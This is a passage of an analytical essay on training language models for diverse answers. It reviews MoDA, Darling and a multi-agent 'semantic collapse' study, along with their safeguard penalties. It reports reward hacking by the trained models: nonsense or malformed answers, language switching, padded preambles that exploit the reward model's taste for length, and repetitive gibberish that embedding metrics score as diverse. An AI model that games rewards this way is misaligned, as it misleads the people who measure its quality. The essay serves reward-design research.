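Raising the weight in the sum from 1 to 10 brought diversity close to its maximum but cut accuracy to 5.7%. Five of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored well above that, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. In this training run, as in the earlier example, the sum favored poor but unusual answers.

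The ablation also exposes a weakness in the paper's main comparison. For everyday open-ended prompts, it plots the diversity of responses written with roles against accuracy measured without them. The collapsed model in the fourth row would look healthy on that plot, with an accuracy of 64.5%. MoDA's accuracy with roles was a reassuring 71.6%, but that version had a diversity of 2.69, compared with 4.40 in the main results and 9.04 when the model reasons before it answers. In that last setting, MoDA's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

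Each of the three penalties used with the threshold targets a way a model could earn the diversity reward without giving a better set of answers. The paper reports evidence of some of these exploits and presents another only as a possibility.

| Safeguard | Expected exploit | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality threshold | Irrelevant or malformed responses | Yes, in the runs that rewarded diversity heavily without a threshold |
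| Length penalty | Wordy responses | Yes, even with the penalty |
| Language penalty | Switching language | Yes, severely in one model |
| Format penalty | Odd formatting or mentions of the role label | No reported case |

Language switching was worst in GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model. The usual penalty has a weight of 0.1, while lowering the similarity to the nearest neighbour from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 5 points to the reward, so a model might gain more from switching languages than it loses to the penalty. For GLM-4-9B, the researchers raised the weight to 100 according to the paper's text, or 10 according to its list of settings. Darling's word-based variant also switched languages, so this exploit seems to be common.

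The wordiness also appeared in GLM-4-9B, which began its responses with needless phrases such as "As a model". *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes this to the reward model, which gives higher scores to long responses, so GLM-4-9B was exploiting the quality reward more than the diversity reward. The length penalty applies only above 512 tokens, so it couldn't prevent a short preamble. Removing the preambles raised the NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the model's 4.14 before training.

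The format penalty may not have been used. It appears in the main formula, but the pseudocode includes only the other two penalties, and the settings give no weight for it.

None of the penalties addresses responses that differ mainly in superficial details. When asked for a rum cocktail, the original model alternated between a piña colada and a margarita, which is normally made with tequila. MoDA suggested a mojito and five drinks with names such as "Jungle Drifter", "Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean". Those three all contain dark rum with pineapple and lime juice plus a few extras, so their recipes are more alike than their names suggest.

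The study also retrained Darling on the same Qwen3 model and got weaker results than the original paper. With Darling's own method of choosing prompts, the effective number of different responses rose only from 2.01 to 2.45 on average, and general accuracy stayed at about 63%. With MoDA's training prompts, that number rose to 3.12, but accuracy fell to 57.9%. The replication is weak because the researchers who ran it were promoting another method, but it suggests that Darling's gains depend on the model and the prompts.

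### Distance in meaning without any meaning

Staying varied through a long conversation with other models is a harder test. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked to each other for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations soon stopped moving further in meaning from where they began. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range of meaning.

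Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for diverse output. They used embeddings to measure diversity within a run, as the distance between the current ten rounds and the first ten, and across runs, as the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage.

Of the remedies, only the trained model produced a statistically significant rise in diversity across runs. Diversity within runs did not reliably improve. Kong and colleagues read the transcripts and found that each conversation had broken down into repetitive and often nonsensical sequences. The distance between runs had grown because these sequences differed from run to run. Conversations can be far apart by this measure even if each only repeats a different meaningless string, so the researchers did not count the increase as an improvement.

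Another of their experiments had the opposite result. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times as large, but the measured diversity across runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02, because such random text had almost the same embedding in every run. Embeddings can therefore make nonsense look extremely diverse or almost identical, depending on the kind of nonsense.

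This experiment used one small model, one version of the reward and only three runs, so the failure doesn't apply directly to Darling or MoDA. Both include a quality score that could prevent nonsense from being rewarded, provided the reward model gives nonsense a low score. In this experiment, the trained model kept repeating the same strings, so its vocabulary stopped growing early in the conversations. A simple count of different words therefore revealed the breakdown, which embedding distance had scored as a success.
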